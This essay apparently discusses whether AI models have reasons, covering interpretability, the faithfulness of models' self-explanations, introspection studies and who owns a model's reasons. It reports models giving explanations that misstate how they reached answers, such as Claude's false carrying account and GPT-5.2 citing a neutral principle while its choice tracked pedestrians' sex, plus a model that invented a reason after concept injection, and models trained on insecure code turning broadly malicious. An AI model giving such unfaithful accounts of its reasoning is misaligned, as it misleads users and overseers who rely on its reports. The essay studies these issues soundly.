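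Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and plan the defence accordingly, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. Both guide behaviour and have to be fairly consistent, so a probe for one could easily detect the other. To tell them apart, we have to change the stakes while keeping the evidence the same. For example, the bank could tell SmartCredit that an insurer will cover any loss on Lucie's loan, which doesn't change her finances. If the program's internal estimate of her chance of defaulting then falls, that estimate doesn't depend only on evidence about her.

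For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the training, standing instructions, prompt, available tools and earlier conversation. They compare studying only a model's internals to studying a single ostrich feather, from which nobody would guess that flight exists. They expect work on internals to supply less than half of the explanation, though they don't dismiss it.

Cappelen and Dever have since gone further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), which maintains that sophisticated language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and rejects attempts to settle the matter by starting from low-level computational details. According to Friedman and Duede, Cappelen and Dever now argue that findings about mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting mental states. They imagine a module that constrains how a brain behaves without being directly involved in its neural circuits.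 Recording neurons would never reveal the module, but we could not explain the brain's behaviour without it.

The example is less troubling for artificial networks than for brains. A network's output depends only on its inputs, its weights, the activations they produce, and chance. If a network contained something like the imagined module, it would have to be a pattern in the inputs, weights and activations, and researchers might find it by looking for larger patterns.

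*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that a system's utterances can be meaningful even if the system has no mental states and does nothing intentionally. If the same is true of scores, 550 can mean that Lucie is a bad risk without SmartCredit believing anything about her. We could then find out what the score means without learning whether anyone gave it to her for a reason.

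Behaviour can mislead as well. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, recalls Clever Hans, a horse that answered 7 × 2 by tapping its hoof fourteen times. Hans was responding to small movements of the people watching. Grzankowski concludes that we should look inside a system, because correct answers do not establish intelligence and it matters how the system produces them. But the psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered how Hans produced his answers without looking inside the horse, by changing who knew the answer and what Hans could see.

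A list of correct answers doesn't show whether a program multiplies by looking up a table or by repeated addition, the two methods that Lyons distinguished. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to predict the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires its steps to match the network's own. They say that the reason for a prediction lies in the network's internal mechanisms. This is true of explanatory reasons, but an explanation's steps can match the network's perfectly without showing that the prediction was reasonable.

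*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers who look inside networks already depend on behaviour, because they confirm what a component does by its effects on the output. Hornischer and Leitgeb, for instance, counted it as a success when LeNet named a different digit. Williams and colleagues also doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. A regulator who asks whether Lucie's postcode counted against her may need a much coarser description than an engineer who wants to repair the program, and both descriptions can be accurate.

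The regulator could combine the two kinds of evidence. SmartCredit's engineers would look for internal states that respond to the postcode, suppress them and record the new score. They would then restore those states and change only the postcode on Lucie's form. If her score rises from 550 to about 610 both times, the postcode almost certainly lowered it by about 60 points, even if the bank cited only missed payments in its letter.

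## When a model's stated reasons differ from its computation

Lucie could not ask SmartCredit why it had given her 550, but a language model will nearly always produce a fluent reply when someone asks why it gave an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which the reply was false, although it contained a good reason for the answer.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

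Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, got the reply from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model adds 36 and 59 by several parallel paths without writing out any steps. The path that finds the last digit uses the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is wrong by less than 5 picks out the right one. Here the network's rough estimate is 92, which is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85.

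The researchers checked this by suppressing the features that register the final 6. The model then confidently answered 98, as though both numbers had ended in 9. That fits the account of the last digits, but 88 is the number ending in 8 nearest to 92, so some more precise path must have kept the answer in the nineties. When they suppressed the features for the final 9 instead, the model answered 91, not the 92 we would expect from 6 + 6. The account is therefore incomplete, and Anthropic accepts that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts.

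When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They traced how Claude computed 95 in that conversation too and found the same parallel paths. Anthropic suggests that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but has to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such a guide.

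Carrying is a sound method, so anyone who works through Claude's reply has a conclusive reason to believe that 36 + 59 = 95. Since she can check each step herself, it doesn't matter to her where the reply came from. But the reply is a false explanation of why the network produced 95.

People also give reasons that differ from how they reached an answer. A woman may see at once that 36 + 59 is 95, perhaps because it is one less than 36 + 60. When her son asks how she got it, she explains it by carrying, because that is how his school teaches it. This is a good answer if he wanted to know how she can be sure, but it is untrue if he wanted to know what she did, though she may sincerely believe it, like some of the people Nisbett and Wilson studied. McDowell could say that the reason she can give and defend justifies her belief, whatever her brain did, but he could not say that she reached the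 answer by carrying.

Once she has done the carrying, her belief can also be based on it. If the carrying had given 94, she would have stopped to look for the mistake. Researchers could test whether Claude's answer depends on its explanation in this way by changing the 15 in the explanation to 14 and checking whether the model then withdraws its answer of 95.

A false account of how a model added two numbers does little harm, because the reader can check the sum. But nobody can prove from a short description that a patient has heart disease, so a doctor who relies on a model's judgement needs to know what it depended on. Otherwise she can't tell which other patients the model will get wrong.

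### How often stated reasons match

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from that need. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions. They turned records from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, into questions with two possible answers. Eighteen models answered the questions and explained their answers. Five predictor models then had to guess how each model would answer a second question from the same dataset, which usually differed in no more than two details. They guessed once without the explanation and once with it, for 7,000 pairs of questions. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

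normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, if explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of every 30 errors, a gain of 30%. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%, so even the best explanations left about two thirds of the errors. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading: all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

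In one of the moral dilemmas, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle is a respectable reason for continuing, just as carrying is a respectable reason for answering 95, but the sex of the pedestrians seems to have made the difference. Most misleading explanations were not like this one. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's sex, race or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely, but changing the level of education made it about 1.4 times as likely. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble putting complicated criteria into words, rather than hiding a bias.

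An explanation can score well without describing the computation. Someone who believed Claude's account of carrying would predict its answers to other sums correctly, because carrying and the parallel paths both give the right totals. The test measures what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness, which the doctor needs most, but it shows much less about explanatory faithfulness.

A more direct test is to supply the information missing according to a model's stated reason. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave small open models several candidates with short profiles and asked which one they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. Llama-3.1-8B's stated reason for ruling out one film was that its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, the model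 switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length had no effect.

Over 387 such items with three models, when only one of the two sentences led a model to choose the edited profile, it was the relevant one about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. But three other models showed no clear effect, and neither did the original three when they had six options instead of four. With six options, an irrelevant sentence led models to choose the edited profile more often when Rastogi added it to the criticised profile than to an unmentioned one. So part of the effect may come from where the new text appears, whatever its content. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile already contained the information cited as missing.

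Larger models may be better at saying what would change their answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models what change to a text would reverse their own verdict on it, and reports a correlation of 0.87 between a model's size and how often the change worked. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend within two families of open models but no clear one among the leading commercial models. Interpretability tools, which look inside the network, gave no improvement in the evaluation that *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes.

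### Reports of internal states

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to come from introspection. Mayne and colleagues have some evidence against this. They found that a model's own explanations helped predictors anticipate its behavior more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. They infer that models have privileged access to themselves, as a person can tell that she is hungry without watching her own behavior.

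The inference is plausible but not secure, because the other models had given the same answer to one question but may have weighed the details differently. A near copy of the model might have explained its answer just as well. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites an earlier study of judgements about language in which similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage of self-report. An accurate self-report is not enough either. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly reported its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Another model could work out the temperature equally well by reading the sentence.

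*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment that comes closer to the recruiter's situation. Researchers trained two models to make choices by weighting the attributes of the options in randomly chosen ways. In a separate conversation, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The answers correlated with the weights that governed the models' choices, at 0.54 and 0.50. The higher correlation accounts for about 29% of the variation. The models could not have guessed random weights from general ideas about what people prefer, and they could not see their earlier choices. But training may also have given them a stored fact about themselves, such as "I care about price", which they could repeat without monitoring any decision. A recruiter who had read her employer's table could report her bias in the same way.

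To rule out stored facts as the source of a model's answers, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) changed a model's internal state and asked whether it noticed. The researchers recorded the activations that a word such as "bread" produces and subtracted the average for other words. They then added the resulting pattern to the activations of Claude models while asking whether they detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. It also reported the injection before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept, and the same patterns did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

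In another experiment, they put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it answered that the word was an accident. When they had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, it said the word was intended and made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. So the model's report of its intention depended on an earlier internal state, as a genuine self-report should, but the model made up the reason it gave.

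Later studies differ on how far a model's reports diverge from its computation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) examined only the first word or part of a word in the model's reply, and found evidence that the network processes information about its own state before it answers. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that changing the wording could change what models reported about their states even when the states stayed the same. These results are compatible if a network can report some of its states but not others. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discuss Gurnee and colleagues' discovery of such a set of reportable states in the middle layers of a language model. These states would be statable, in the sense used for GY and P.S., whether or not they are conscious. The paths that added 36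 and 59 were apparently not statable, since Claude described a different method.

### Which entity has the reasons?

An explanatory reason needs no owner, but a motivating reason has to be somebody's. The distinction between personal and subpersonal levels also assumes a whole agent whose parts we can describe. With the woman at the table nobody has to ask who that is. With a language model there are several candidates, which Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare:

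| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network, considered as an abstract function | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| Physical instance | The hardware that runs the model | One conversation can move between servers, and one chip can serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | A conversation can switch from one model to another |
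| Thread | The successive virtual instances in one conversation | It can be spread over several models and machines |
| Persona | The character the model adopts, such as a helpful assistant | It may be no more than a role |

Chalmers prefers the thread, because it lasts as long as the conversation does. Jonathan Birch denies that any one subject lasts through a conversation. A language model produces text one token, or piece of a word, at a time, with a separate run through the network for each. Birch thinks the transcript and the unchanged weights are not enough to make these runs one continuing subject. If he is right, whatever added 36 and 59 no longer existed when the model was asked about the addition.

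Beckmann and Butlin reply that each run also draws on intermediate results from earlier in the conversation. When the model Llama 3 70B predicts the 101st token, it has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers, for a total of about 8.2 million. Birch could answer that these numbers contain nothing new, because the network could recompute them all from the transcript and the weights. But people also count a memory as their own because of how they came to have it, and would still do so if a diary contained the same information. This makes the virtual instance a reasonable candidate, though it doesn't show that the links are of the right kind to make a mind.

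Beckmann and Butlin also take personas seriously because researchers have found directions in a network's activations that correspond to character traits. Models trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code can become broadly malicious in conversations unrelated to code. A persona therefore seems to have a stable basis inside the network. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether the individual is a virtual instance, a persona within one instance, or a persona that recurs across a model's conversations.

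Whether the individual is a virtual instance or a recurring persona affects what an unfaithful explanation is. GPT-5.2 answered the two versions of the dilemma separately. On the virtual instance view, the individual that explained its principle never broke it, because a different individual swerved. The explanation is still misleading, since what one instance does is good evidence of what another instance of the same model would have done. If the individual is a recurring persona, it did break its own principle. And if Claude's assistant persona is the agent in the addition case, the parallel paths are subpersonal, like the computation of depth. The cases still differ, because Claude gave an account of how it added, whereas the woman at the table never claimed to have done trigonometry.

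Each candidate can have motivating reasons only if it has something like beliefs and desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein make half of the case that models do. They argue that language models meet five conditions from leading theories of representation: their internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models write, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of things such as colours and directions, and arise from training, which is a process of selection.

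Beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for these suggestive but inconclusive. Models make promising plans in games, but it is unclear whether their outputs in general are consistent enough for us to explain them by goals. This assessment seems fair. Their view also makes it harder to identify what has the beliefs and desires, since they think questions about representation primarily concern the underlying language model, while questions about action concern the chatbot that developers build on it.

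### Giving and asking for reasons

The philosopher Robert Brandom developed Sellars's idea in a way that seems to avoid the question of what happens inside the speaker. He holds that someone who asserts something takes on a commitment. Those who understand her know what she has committed herself to, what would entitle her to that commitment, and what is incompatible with it. Brandom (2018) describes the space of reasons as the space speakers move about in by talking, because these commitments and entitlements determine what counts as a reason for what.

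Suppose a pupil says that 36 + 59 is 95 and that she got it by carrying. Her answer commits her to denying that the sum is 94. If her teacher proves that she never carried anything, she must withdraw her claim about the method, but she remains entitled to her answer as long as she can show that it is right. Brandom's account thus separates the claim about the sum from the claim about the method, which Claude's reply conflates. We can then check whether a model withdraws only the claim that has been disproved.

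In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) uses this account to argue that a machine belongs in the space of reasons as long as it can play what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. On this view, a neural network's enormous complexity is no obstacle. That seems right, since pupils can give and ask for reasons even though nobody understands their brains.

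Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, replies that models only appear to play the game of giving and asking for reasons. Brandom distinguishes following a rule from merely behaving in a regular way that fits it. Children learn to speak among people who treat them as committed to what they say and hold them to it, whereas training adjusts a model to reproduce statistical patterns. Sambrotta therefore regards a chatbot's assertions as simulations, or "degenerate speech acts", because nobody has undertaken the commitments that go with them.

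The point about statistics is weak by itself. A description of how a system learned doesn't establish what it learned. For example, the network that learned addition modulo 113 ended up with a procedure rather than a table of likely answers. Physiologists could also describe a child's learning without mentioning commitments, and McDowell would agree that their description leaves open whether she responds to reasons. Sambrotta's point about accountability is stronger because it doesn't depend on how the training worked.

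*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) bases its whole case on accountability. To undertake a commitment, a speaker must hold a position in a practice where others can challenge her, penalise her and withdraw her entitlements. People assess what a model writes, and only they bear the consequences of relying on it. Fenoglio calls the accountability criterion positional and says no behavioural evidence could show that a system meets it. Accurate introspection would not help either, since a model could report its internal states reliably without being answerable for the reports.

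On this view, even a model that always withdrew the right claim would be outside the space of reasons. Marchettoni's criterion depends on what a system can do, so whether a model is inside that space is partly an empirical question. Muhammad tried to answer it in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* by stipulating an empirical finding that conflicted with a premise of one explanation a Claude model had given. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing anything. Muhammad concludes that such explanations are tools within our space of reasons. A single conversation is little evidence about models in general, but the test is sensible if behaviour counts.

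Under Fenoglio's criterion, it is hard to see how anyone could come to hold the position unless others had good grounds for granting it. Parents begin to hold a child to her word when she can remember what she said and change what she does, and we can look for those capacities in a machine. But holding someone to her word also requires that she still be there afterwards, which brings back the problem of identifying the individual. Suppose that Lucie's bank replaces SmartCredit with a language model, which tells her that she missed two payments. She proves that she paid on time. If the individual was a virtual instance and its conversation is over, it can't take the claim back. The same model can write her an apology in a new conversation, but only the bank can reopen her application.
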